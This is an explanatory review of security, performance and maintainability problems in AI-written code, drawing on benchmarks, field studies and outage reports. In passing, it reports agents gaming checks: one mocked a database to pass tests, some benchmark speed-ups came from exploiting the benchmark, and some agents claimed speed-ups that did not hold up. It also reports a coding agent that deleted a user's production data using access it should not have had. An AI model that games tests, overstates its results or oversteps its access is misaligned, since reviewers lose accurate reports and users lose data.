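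The same weaknesses appear in code from different models, but counts of them can mislead. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, had three chatbots write nine office scripts and asked Claude Code to review them. Nine of the 17 types of weakness it reported appeared in code from all three chatbots. They conclude that no chatbot wrote safer code than the others. However, they limited the reviewer to five findings per script, which made similar totals for the three chatbots almost inevitable. The reviewer returned exactly 45 findings for the nine scripts.

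### Scoring the same code for function and security

Several benchmarks now run two sets of tests on each program, one for function and one for security. *BaxBench*, from 2025, has 392 tasks that each require the complete server side of a web application. Security experts wrote attacks to run against the resulting programs. The best model, OpenAI's o1, produced working code in 62% of tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs.

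More recent results look better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three small reruns in which 65–75% of working solutions withstood the attacks, even though the prompts included no reminder about security. But solutions that withstand one set of attacks may still be vulnerable to others. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) automatically generated new attacks for BaxBench's 28 scenarios and found more than twice as many insecure solutions as the original attacks had. A manual audit found only one unsound attack among 71, so BaxBench's original scores were probably too generous.

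Zhao and colleagues built SusVibes from 186 vulnerabilities that people had introduced into open-source Python projects. For each one, they went back to the version before the vulnerability was fixed and deleted the affected feature. A coding agent then had to rewrite the feature from a description that did not mention the vulnerability. The project's older tests checked whether the feature worked, and the tests that developers had added with the fix checked whether the vulnerability was back. SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working solutions. Its code worked on 57.0% of tasks but was both working and secure on only 11.8%, so 79.3% of its working solutions were vulnerable.

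Wu and colleagues' benchmark, LSCBench, extends this approach to seven programming languages and newer models. It turns each of 150 vulnerabilities into three tasks, in which the agent rewrites a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. Six agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but code that was also secure in only 16.4% to 25.1%. The top scorer, Claude Fable 5, avoided the flaw in all three tasks for only about 12% of the vulnerabilities.

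The results varied widely by type of weakness:

| Weakness | What secure code has to do | Attempts that were working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Stay within the memory it has reserved | 34.3% |
| Paths and files | Keep file access inside the permitted folders | 24.3% |
| Injection | Stop input from running as a command | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | Limit the objects that uploaded data can create | 19.0% |
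| Access control | Check who may do what | 18.3% |
| Input validation | Reject unacceptable input | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Refuse to fetch forbidden addresses for a user | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Withhold data the recipient should not have | 0.7% |

The last figure is one success in 144 attempts. Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether the code itself contains the knowledge needed to avoid the flaw. A programmer can see from the code that an array needs a bounds check, but which data to withhold or which addresses to refuse depends on how people will use the system and who might attack it. The invoice flaw is of this second type, although the word "their" in the request gave the agent a hint.

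These failures are arguably due in part to the incomplete specifications, which deliberately left out security. The researchers had also turned off interaction, so the agents could not ask which data was confidential, as a careful engineer probably would. But a user who gives an agent a similar request in practice still gets the same vulnerable code.

These percentages do not estimate how often everyday AI-written code is vulnerable, because every task in SusVibes and LSCBench involves a feature that invites a security mistake. For most of LSCBench, the researchers also chose the hardest cases they could find, judged by the size of the fix and of the project. The gap between working code and code that is also secure is much smaller on easier tasks, such as the functions in the CWEval benchmark, which average about ten lines. Al Mamun and Uddin report that on CWEval, Claude Code running Sonnet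 5.5 with a prompt that stressed security wrote working code in 94.2% of attempts and working, secure code in 86.7%.

Code length is probably not the main reason for this difference. In LSCBench, the agents did no worse on security when rebuilding part of a project than when filling in one function, and GPT-5.6 Sol did considerably better. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a missing function can steer an agent towards the original, vulnerable design, while an agent that writes a whole module can choose its own design.

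### Is the gap closing?

Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* has the longest series of comparable results. Endor Labs runs an extended version of SusVibes on new agents as they come out, and tells them to follow good security practice without mentioning a particular vulnerability. The company sells security tools for coding agents, so it benefits when their code looks unsafe. Haynes (2026) reports the benchmark's results from September 2026 in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*.

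| Agent and model | Tested or published | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code | Working but vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2026 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% | 47.5% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% | 73.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% | 40.2% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% | 48.0% |
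| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% | 49.8% |

Among patches that passed their functional tests, the share that were secure rose from 14% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 43% with Fable 5.1. Yet the share of all tasks that ended in code that worked but was vulnerable hardly changed, going from 47.5% to 49.8%. Many tasks that once ended in a failed test now end in secure code, but others now end in vulnerable code that passes.

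Haynes describes the rise from roughly 30% to 42% as a step change, but this compares the two newest models only with their immediate predecessors. GPT-5.5 had already reached 36% in April, and Claude Opus 5 had reached 44% before either of them, so progress looks more gradual. Haynes also points out that passing the tests did not show which 67 of Fable 5.1's 156 working patches were secure, so someone would have to check all of them. Assuming half an hour per patch at $100 an hour, that review would cost $7,800, compared with $672 to generate the code. Half an hour may be too little for some flaws. In one task, from the Vyper compiler, the vulnerability depended on the order of two lines, and the functional tests passed with either order.

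Memorised code makes the trend harder to interpret. The projects are public, so a model may have seen the official fix during training. Endor Labs removes solutions that appear to come from memory, which changes the ranking. Compagna reports that Opus 5's security score is 32.4% without these solutions and would be 46.4% with them, while Fable 5.1's is 37.4% without them and would be 41.3% with them. Memorised code can also reintroduce a vulnerability. Wu and colleagues' security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each model and found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the project's original code, including the flaw.

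Security also depends on the software around the model. Fable 5 scored 19.6% on security in Claude Code but 29% in Cursor, according to Endor Labs. That gap is larger than the gap between many of the models, and a buyer who compares only models would miss it.

Instructions can have an even larger effect. Wu and colleagues repeated their test on four models with one added sentence asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of working, secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and by about 16 to 17 percentage points for two others, with little change in how often the code worked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one point. The added sentence barely helped with information exposure or forged server requests, which fits the view that the agents did not know the policy.

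Older models gained less from more specific help. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of vulnerability to avoid, its score rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and the share of working solutions fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. The baseline in that test already included a general security reminder, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. Still, the LSCBench result means that some vulnerabilities in AI-written code arise because users don't ask for security, and that asking leaves most of the hard cases unsolved.

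### People who fix vulnerabilities with AI help

Benchmarks usually leave out the developer, who might notice a bad suggestion or accept it too readily. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to measure the developer's effect. Participants receive a vulnerable Python program and must find and repair the flaw, sometimes with an AI assistant and sometimes without. They can run a visible set of functional and security tests as often as they like. After the final submission, hidden "Ghost Tests" check whether the same weakness can be exploited in other ways.

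A patch that passes the visible functional tests but fails any security test, visible or hidden, counts as a "fake fix". For instance, a participant might block the one malicious input in the visible tests and leave the underlying flaw in place. Biolo and colleagues expect people to work faster with AI help but to produce more fake fixes.

So far they have published the plan and a pilot with eight PhD students. Each student repaired two programs with GPT-4o mini and two without it, taking at most 20 minutes per program.

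| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 16 | 16 |
| Passed the functional tests | 9 | 8 |
| Passed all security tests | 7 | 8 |
| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 7 |
| Mean time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

Both fake fixes came from the group without AI, which ran against the hypothesis, but two cases are far too few to count as evidence for either side. If they had fallen at random among the 32 submissions, both would have landed in that group about 24% of the time. GPT-4o mini is also an old and weak model by 2026 standards. Participants who did not understand the vulnerabilities said they trusted the assistant's output with little checking, which is perhaps the more useful observation. The main study will recruit 60 freelance developers and let them choose among three assistants.

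The expectation that AI assistance makes code less secure comes from earlier research, which Biolo and colleagues summarise. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found weaknesses in about 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions for security-relevant prompts. Perry and colleagues (2023) studied 47 people and found that those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one in four of five tasks, but rated their solutions as more secure. Sandoval and colleagues (2023) studied 58 people on one task in C and found only marginal differences between those with and without an assistant. Asare and colleagues (2024) found that Copilot improved security on the harder of two problems. These studies used assistants that completed or suggested short pieces of code. They are still a good reason to measure confidence separately from security, but they provide little evidence about the vulnerability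 rate of an agent that can run tests and revise its own work.

### Comparing AI code with human code

SusVibes cannot show how people would have done compared with the benchmark score of 37%. Zhao and colleagues chose only features that human programmers had first written with a vulnerability, so the original programmers would score zero by design. *SecureVibeBench*, a set of 105 tasks in C and C++, makes the conditions more equal by starting the agent at the point in the project's history where a person introduced the flaw. The agent and the person then have the same context, but the tasks still come from cases in which the person failed.

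Studies that collect human and AI code separately avoid this problem but have others. In *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, Egli and Balebako (2026) find that published comparisons contradict each other about whether human or AI code is safer, and trace some of the disagreement to unequal conditions. Cotroneo and colleagues compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java, but gave the models only a function's first line and its short description, both taken from the finished human code. The human programmers had started from something else and probably knew more about the project. Licorish and colleagues gave both sides the same 72 tasks, but one person wrote all the human solutions, so the result may reflect that person more than programmers in general.

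The wording of the task can determine a study's result. In LSCBench, adding one sentence about security to the prompt nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, which is enough to reverse many comparisons. A study that recruits developers for "security research" but gives the model a purely functional prompt reminds only the developers to think about security.

Measurement is another source of disagreement. Cotroneo's and Licorish's teams used static analysis, which can cover half a million samples but misses some flaws and raises false alarms. Human and AI code differ in style, so a scanner may raise more false alarms for one than for the other, which could skew the comparison. Attacking the running program gives stronger evidence but finds only the weaknesses that someone wrote an attack for.

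Researchers also have to decide which programs to count. A program that does nothing has no exploitable flaw, so Egli and Balebako recommend checking that code works before checking its security. The choice of model matters too. Biolo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sajadi and colleagues in which Llama 3.3 introduced roughly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as human developers when fixing reported software problems. However, the study tested an older model without the tools that let an agent explore a project and test its changes.

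Commercial interests can influence which results reach the public and how companies present them. Endor Labs sells protection against the flaws it counts. Alibaba's Qwen team helped to build LSCBench, used its own model to draft the specifications and help write the tests, and entered that model in the comparison. Qwen finished mid-table, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. Neither interest makes the results wrong, and both benchmarks rely on attacks or tests with a definite outcome, so the scores are harder to slant than their interpretation. For example, the same September results can be used to report that 57% of working patches are vulnerable or that working patches are three times as likely to be secure as in February.

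These studies do not establish whether current agents write more or less secure code than the people whose work they are taking over. None of them compared several current agents with a varied group of developers by giving both the same instructions, project and tools and then attacking the programs that worked.

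## Why does code that passes its tests fail under load?

Unlike the vulnerabilities in the security benchmarks, a performance flaw can do harm without an attacker. Code that returns the right answer for one user and a small database can become slow, run out of memory or stop responding when thousands of customers use it at once.

Gao and colleagues note in their survey that performance problems in AI-written code show up with large amounts of data or many simultaneous users, and a normal test suite has neither. The test database holds a handful of records. Tests usually run one request at a time, so nothing competes for locks, connections or memory. Outside services answer instantly, often because a mock (a stand-in that returns a fixed answer) has replaced them. These conditions keep tests quick and repeatable, but they also let slow code through. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, gives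 the example of an agent that gets a slow query past the unit tests by mocking the database.

### One query per order

Suppose the subscription company wants a page that lists a day's orders with each customer's name. A coding agent writes this:

```
def orders_page(day):
    orders = database.find_orders(day)
    for order in orders:
        order.customer = database.find_customer(order.customer_id)
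    return show(orders)
```

The first line of the function runs one query to fetch the orders, and the loop runs one more for each order. Programmers call this the N+1 query problem. If every query takes 2 milliseconds (ms), a page with *n* orders spends 2(*n* + 1) ms on the database.

| Orders on the page | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (in the test suite) | 4 | 8 ms |
| 20 | 21 | 42 ms |
| 200 | 201 | 0.4 s |
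| 2,000 | 2,001 | 4 s |

The page shows correct results however many orders there are, so no functional test fails. Fetching all the customers in a single query fixes the problem, because the page then needs only two queries for any number of orders. Those two queries take longer as they return more rows, but the page avoids 2,000 separate trips to the database.

A reviewer can look for a database call inside a loop, but the call isn't always visible in the diff, because many libraries run a query whenever the code reads something like `order.customer.name`. A test can still catch the flaw by counting queries instead of measuring time. If the page runs more queries for 30 orders than for three, the test fails, even on a fast machine with hardly any data.

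### Waiting times near full capacity

The four seconds assume that the page has the database to itself. On a busy system, requests also wait for each other. The simplest model of this gives

mean response time = *S* / (1 − *U*)

where *S* is the service time, meaning how long a request takes with nothing ahead of it, and *U* is the utilisation, the share of the time that the server is busy. If λ requests arrive per second, *U* = λ*S*.

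The formula follows from two steps. An arriving request waits for an average of *L* others already in the system, so its average response time is *R* = *S* + *LS*. By Little's law, a general result about queues, *L* = λ*R*. Substituting gives *R* = *S* + *UR*, and solving for *R* gives the formula.

The model assumes that one server handles requests one at a time, in order of arrival. Requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, service times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution), nobody gives up, and utilisation stays below 100%. With a service time of 50 ms, the results are:

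| Requests per second | Utilisation | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 56 ms |
| 10 | 50% | 100 ms |
| 18 | 90% | 500 ms |
| 19.6 | 98% | 2.5 s |

Between the last two rows, traffic grows by 9% and the response time grows fivefold. A slight slowdown in the code has a similar effect. A developer who times a single request will probably not notice a change that raises the service time from 50 to 54 ms. At 18 requests per second, though, that change raises utilisation to 97.2% and the mean response time from 0.5 to 1.9 seconds.

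Real systems depart from these assumptions. When several servers share one queue, waits stay short up to a higher utilisation than the formula predicts, while bursts of traffic make waits longer. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how delay rises with utilisation than for predicting a particular delay.

### Races, pools, memory and retries

In a race condition, the result depends on the order in which simultaneous operations run. If a customer clicks "refund" twice, both requests may check for an earlier payment before either one issues a payment, and the customer is paid twice. A test that sends one request after the other misses this error because the second request always finds the first payment. Testing every order is rarely practical, since two threads (sequences of instructions that run side by side) with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Reviewers can instead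 look for a check followed by an action that relies on it, where something could change in between.

A connection pool is a fixed set of database connections that requests borrow and return. By Little's law, the average number in use is the arrival rate times the holding time, so 50 requests per second that each hold a connection for 20 ms use only one on average. If the code keeps its connection while it calls an outside payment provider, and the provider starts taking one second to respond, the same traffic needs 50 connections. A pool of 20 runs out, and pages unrelated to payments stop loading too. Reviewers can look for connections held during outside calls and for error paths that never return them.

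Memory grows without limit when a program keeps adding to a list or cache and never removes anything. At 10 KB per customer, 100 test customers take up 1 MB and a million real ones take up 10 GB. Restarting the program empties the memory, so a team that releases a new version every day may not see the problem until releases stop for a long holiday. Reviewers can find the flaw by looking for long-lived collections with no size limit or expiry. This check is useful for agents' work because *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents fix performance problems most often by adding a cache.

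Retry storms begin when an overloaded service fails some requests and its callers send them again, which adds to the load. If each of three layers of a system tries up to three times, one click can make the bottom layer send 27 requests. Retries look harmless in tests because the mocked service works the first time. A reviewer should check whether retries have a limit and a growing, randomised delay, and whether another layer already retries.

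### The DynamoDB disruption of October 2025

A race condition between two automated programs disrupted much of Amazon's cloud on 19 and 20 October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the flaw was in the automation that keeps the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, up to date. One component, the Planner, regularly writes new plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Three independent Enactors apply these plans, each checking once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. The failure went as follows:

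1. One Enactor passed its check and began to apply a plan, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up to delete plans much older than its own.
4. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was by then out of date.
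5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the active one, and left the address with no machines behind it.

This is the same flaw as the double refund, on a larger scale. The system checked a condition, then acted on the result after a delay. At normal speed, the delay was short enough that the result was still valid. The deletion also left the system in a state that blocked further automatic updates, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

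Engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption continued until 2:20 p.m. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its leases (temporary claims) on many servers and tried to renew them all. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before finishing, and the system queued them again. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers ended it by limiting new work and restarting machines to clear the queues.

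AWS already ran large-scale tests and has said it will add one that exercises this recovery process. It attributes the disruption to a defect in its automation and does not mention AI.

### A load test on the wrong hardware

Load testing can miss a flaw if the test differs from production in the one respect that matters. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes an update to the servers that carry traffic to Microsoft's email and office services. The update passed its load tests and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. It made threads compete for a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. This competition is worse on machines with more processor cores, and the load tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer cores.

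According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), reduced capacity, extra traffic from Teams and the North American peak coincided on 12 November 2026. Microsoft considers this combination within normal limits for servers without the defect. Constantin puts the missing capacity at nearly 14%, which would raise the utilisation of the remaining servers from, say, 80% to 93%. As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to healthy ones, which then hit the same flaw. Within two hours, the share of unresponsive servers had peaked at more than 80%. Releasing the update gradually had given little protection because it caused no trouble under normal traffic. The update was also months old by then, so the usual rollback tools could not reverse it quickly.

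Microsoft says AI did not cause the outage, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, warns that unreviewed AI code will lead to similar failures, but concedes that nobody can yet point to an outage caused by AI-written code. Amazon has denied that such code caused its retail outages in March 2026. Replit, which makes a coding agent, did confirm in 2025 that the agent had deleted data from a user's application database, but Hall explains that the agent had access to live data that it should not have had, so load played no part. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak reassurance, because an incident report can describe in detail what code did without identifying who or what wrote it.

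### Do agents make code faster?

Few studies test AI-written services under heavy traffic and record what breaks. Most of the evidence comes from related research on whether agents can speed up existing code.

The GSO benchmark has 102 tasks from ten open-source projects. An agent must make a given script run faster by changing the project, and hidden tests check both correctness and speed. *PerfAgent* (2026) explains that this standard is stricter than in most coding benchmarks because a correct patch must also improve performance, judged against a human expert's optimisation. According to Qi and colleagues' summary of the first results, from 2025, agents solved fewer than 5% of GSO's tasks and achieved less than a quarter of the experts' speed-up on the 498 tasks of SWE-fficiency. Agents were also far behind experts on SWE-Perf, which was built from 140 performance pull requests.

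Those scores come from models that are now old, so they are weak evidence about current agents. The finding that measurement helps may hold for longer. On 81 performance bugs in .NET projects, an agent's success rate rose from 3% to 20% when it benchmarked its own fixes. Speed-up figures also need checking. Cui and Ma (2026), in *PERFOPT-Bench*, tested seven combinations of model and agent software on 12 long tasks and found that some of the largest gains came from shortcuts that exploited the benchmark.

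In real projects, reviewers often have little evidence to work from. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 performance pull requests from agents with 1,130 from people.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 54.4% | 73.3% |
| Offered some evidence of the improvement | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Relied mainly on benchmarks, among those with evidence | 46.1% | 57.2% |
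| Gave a performance figure, among those with evidence | 50.9% | 52.4% |

Agents more often argued from the code alone that a change must be faster, although the gap in benchmark use had closed by the time the study ended in June 2026. Neither group often measured the drawbacks of a change, such as the memory a cache uses. Peng and colleagues classified what the pull requests reported, without rerunning any measurements.

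Qi and colleagues examined 1,262 performance fixes by six agents and, for 30 merged fixes that had changed a test, ran the code before and after. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three improved performance less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the code slower. Because the sample is small, the true share that delivers the claimed improvement could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. More worrying for a reviewer, 14 of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover. Such a change is not always a flaw, but reviewers have no reason to look for it when a pull request is described only as a speed improvement.

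Only 11% of the fixes came with a performance test or benchmark. In one typical exchange, an agent reported cutting a scheduling calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 ms. The maintainers merged the change 1.1 hours later, and nobody reported repeating the measurement. Acceptance depended much more on how often a project had merged agents' work before than on the evidence in the pull request.

### AI-written code in production at Google

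*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on code in actual use. Google's tools recorded which parts of each change came from AI, and the researchers tracked C++ functions for a year. The computing power used by functions written largely by AI grew to 1.31 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times for those written mostly by people. Memory use grew to 1.36 times its starting level for the AI group and 1.25 times for the human group.

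Differences in the code may explain the overhead. AI-written C++ had 39% more warnings about needless copying and memory allocation, used about twice as many hand-written loops, and relied less on the standard library's optimised routines. An overhead of 5% to 8% is about the size of the 4 ms slowdown in the queueing example, so it matters most on servers that are already busy. However, the comparison is observational, and developers may use AI for different kinds of work. The data also pool several generations of models.

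Google's engineers reverted AI-written changes about 10% less often than human-written ones. This suggests fewer sudden breakages, but engineers rarely revert a change because a function uses slightly too much memory.

Tran and colleagues had a model rewrite 50 functions and scored each rewrite 1 if it was more efficient than the original, 0.5 if it was equally efficient and 0 if it was less efficient. Naming the likely inefficiencies in the prompt raised the average score from 0.294 to 0.385, still below the 0.5 given for matching the original.

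### Testing concurrent code

Warnings about concurrency, the handling of simultaneous operations, were almost equally common in Google's AI-written and human-written code (a ratio of 1.01). But they were rare in both, and scanning individual lines is a poor way to find race conditions.

*CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger method. It gave 23 models 115 textbook problems in concurrent programming and tested their programs with a model checker, a tool that systematically explores the possible orders of thread steps, within set limits. GPT-5 did best. On the first attempt, 77% of its programs passed, and it solved 91% of the problems within three attempts. However, the researchers read 115 of the programs that had passed and found nine faulty ones, and some of the recorded failures occurred because the checker ran out of resources.

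The types of error fit the selection effect among stronger models. Mistral 7B, a weak model, made 103 errors that stopped its programs from compiling, but only one race and one deadlock (in which threads wait for each other forever). GPT-5 made only two compilation errors, but six races and two deadlocks. A compiler reports compilation errors immediately, while a program with a race may pass its tests hundreds of times. These models are more than a year old and the problems are small, so current agents' error rate on large concurrent systems is unknown.

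Finding a concurrency bug may be harder than fixing it. ConFixAgent, the AI repair system in *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (2026), failed to fix ten bugs, mainly because it had trouble locating them.

### Load tests and profilers

A load test sends simulated traffic to a system at increasing rates and records response times, errors and resource use. For the orders page, the test would need a database with thousands of orders. It would need a deliberately slow payment provider to expose a drained connection pool, and a run of many hours to expose unbounded memory growth. To catch the problems behind the two outages, it would also need to use production hardware and include recovery from a mass failure.

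A profiler records where a running program spends its time or memory. On the orders page, it would show 2,001 database calls, which would lead a developer straight to the loop. But the profile depends on the workload, and with only three orders it would look unremarkable.

Small slowdowns are hard to measure reliably. In one study that Qi and colleagues cite, the results of identical benchmarks on cloud machines varied by 0.03% to over 100%, and researchers could detect a 10% slowdown only by running the old and new versions on the same machine in random order. Full performance suites for ten Java and Go projects took between 11 minutes and almost nine hours, too long to run on every pull request. Slowdowns in human-written code also go undetected. Another study found significant slowdowns in 19.6% of the changes to Hadoop, a data-processing system, and 67.4% of those to RxJava, a programming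 library.

Load tests are less dependable for finding races because the harmful timing may never occur during the run. A test can instead force that timing by pausing one operation between its check and its action while another runs to completion. For the double refund, this takes a few lines of code. The same technique could have reproduced the DynamoDB failure, but someone has to suspect the gap before they can write the test. AI reviewers are also weak at spotting flaws of this kind.

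## Does AI-generated code cost more to maintain?

Some flaws never cause a failure but make later changes slower or riskier, which adds to a team's working hours, often long after the merge. AI-written code has several patterns that build up this kind of technical debt, most clearly duplication. However, studies that followed agents' code after the merge have found no consistent rise in the work it needs. A controlled experiment also did not find that developers were slower when they extended AI-assisted code written by others.

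### How correct code becomes expensive

Duplicated logic puts the same rule in several places, so a developer who changes the rule has to change it in each one. A hidden dependency is one part of a program relying on a detail of another without any indication in the code. The first refund function, for example, relied on the cancellation code not changing the plan's price. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI-written code copied the outward form of a modular design but still introduced hidden dependencies.

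Code that is longer than necessary gives the next developer more to read before each change. Code that departs from a project's conventions causes problems where it meets older code. If a project stores money in cents and a new module uses dollars, both work until someone passes an amount from one to the other. A team may also merge code that none of its members understands. The developer who has to change it later cannot ask a colleague why it works as it does, and may leave it alone or add code around it.

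### One rule in two places

Some months after the refund function goes live, the subscription company asks an agent for a screen that tells support staff how much a customer would get back. The agent does not look for existing refund code and writes its own:

```
def refund_preview(account):
    monthly_price = account.plan.price / 12
    return account.plan.price - monthly_price * account.months_used
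```

The new function returns *P* − (*P*/12)*m*, where *P* is the plan's price and *m* is the number of months used. The older function returns the same amount, written as *P*(12 − *m*)/12. The tests pass, but the new function has the same flaw as the older one because both read the price of the customer's current plan.

Then a customer who has cancelled complains that their refund was zero. A developer fixes the billing function to use the price the customer paid, but doesn't know about the support screen.

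| Customer, after 3 months of use | Correct refund | Billing system | Support screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, paid $120 | $90 | $90 | $90 |
| Cancelled, paid $120 | $90 | $90 | $0 |
| Active, paid a discounted $96 | $72 | $72 | $90 |

Support staff now tell cancelled customers they will get nothing, and promise discounted customers too much. Each function still passes its own tests because no test compares the two. Searching for the billing function's name does not find the copy, and the two functions share little text. If the screen had called the billing function, one correction would have fixed both.

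The risk that a correction misses a copy grows with the number of copies. If a developer has an independent 80% chance of finding each of three extra copies, a correction reaches all three only 51% of the time (0.8³).

### Duplication and the reviewers' tone

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for duplicates of this type, which do the same thing in different words. They studied 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project. A model converted every function into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the code does. The researchers then compared each new function *f* in a pull request with each function *g* already in the project:

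redundancy score = max cos(**v**(*f*), **v**(*g*))

The duplication score is based only on the closest match among all the pairs compared. It averaged 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. Ordinary measures of length and complexity hardly differed between the two groups, so a team that tracked only those measures would probably not notice the duplication.

The result comes from a single project, and a high score does not confirm that code is duplicated. A pull request that adds more functions has more chances of a close match, which could explain part of the gap.

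Huang and colleagues also used an emotion classifier on review comments from a larger set of 3,858 Python pull requests. Comments on agents' work contained less anger and disgust than comments on people's work, and were more often neutral or joyful. Huang and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. But a reviewer can point out a duplicate politely, or see no reason to get angry with a bot. The study did not check whether the comments mentioned duplication, so their friendly tone is only weak evidence that reviewers overlooked it.

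### Problems that stay in the code

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, measured how long detectable problems last. They collected 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) from 6,299 public projects. Each commit had an explicit sign of AI authorship, such as a bot's account name. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit, then checked whether each new problem was still in the project's latest version.

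About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, for a total of 484,366 problems. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, which are signs of poor structure such as unused variables or error handling that hides every error. Another 6.0% were correctness problems, and 4.7% were security problems. Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% remained in the code.

Some problems disappeared within hours. Others lasted, including a web request without a timeout, which an agent added in December 2024 and which remained more than a year later. Such a request can wait forever if the other server does not answer, and waiting requests can exhaust a connection pool. Problems more than nine months old were about as likely to remain (22.8%) as those less than three months old (21.3%). This suggests that developers fix many problems early and then leave the rest, although the age groups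 come from different commits.

The study has no comparison group of human-written code, because developers may use AI without leaving a trace. Code smells also tend to linger in human-written code, so the 22.7% figure cannot show that problems last longer in AI-generated code. The figure is also approximate, because about 14% of 99 reported problems checked by hand were false alarms, and the method counts a problem as resolved if someone deletes the whole file.

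AI commits fixed slightly more code smells (439,817) than they introduced (432,748), but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

### What happens to agents' code after the merge

Sawada and colleagues compared 508 files created by AI agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects over the same period, and followed each file for six months. In the first month, agents' files received about half as many commits as people's, and the gap narrowed from the fourth month on. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of later commits to agents' files and 16.8% of those to people's files. New features made up 21.8% and 15.1%, respectively.

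*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed individual lines of code instead of files, using 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects. It compared agents' and people's lines within each project. At any given moment, an agent's line was 17% less likely to change than a person's (a hazard ratio of 0.83). Among the lines that did change, the reasons were similar for both groups.

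This result depended on giving every pull request the same weight. When every line counted equally, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical project of 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the others each add ten lines that are never changed. The share of code that changed is therefore 91% if every line counts equally and 1% if every pull request does.

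Other teams reached different conclusions. Popescu and colleagues found that lines of code written by humans outlast those written by every agent they studied. Xia and Miller found that human and agent code survived similarly overall, but that agents' code had more bug fixes. To find out why the answers differ, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, repeated their own analysis in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to track a line that moves and what counts as a change.

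Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, usually lasted longer than human code, and the choice of analysis affected the size of this difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, a more autonomous agent, the result depended on the statistical method. Its code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses that treated lines as independent. But lines in one project often change together, and after the researchers accounted for this, only three of the 22 analyses still showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels. The extra bug fixing that Xia and Miller reported also depended on the method used to classify the reasons for changes.

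Infrequent changes to code can be a good sign or a bad one. Sawada and colleagues warn that developers may avoid code they find hard to understand, and that some files may rarely be used. The support screen in the refund example would count as long-lived code because the developer forgot to correct it.

The studies by Huang, Sawada and Rahman's teams all use AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by AI agents that ends in mid-2025. Their results are therefore not independent, and they describe agents that are now more than a year old.

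### The load on experienced developers

Maintenance includes reviewing and correcting other people's contributions, which usually falls to the people who know a project best. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied the effects of GitHub's release of a Copilot preview in June 2021. The preview officially supported only five programming languages, so they compared Microsoft-owned open-source projects in those languages with projects in other languages, before and after the release. Their data covered 2,755 projects and 1,699 contributors.

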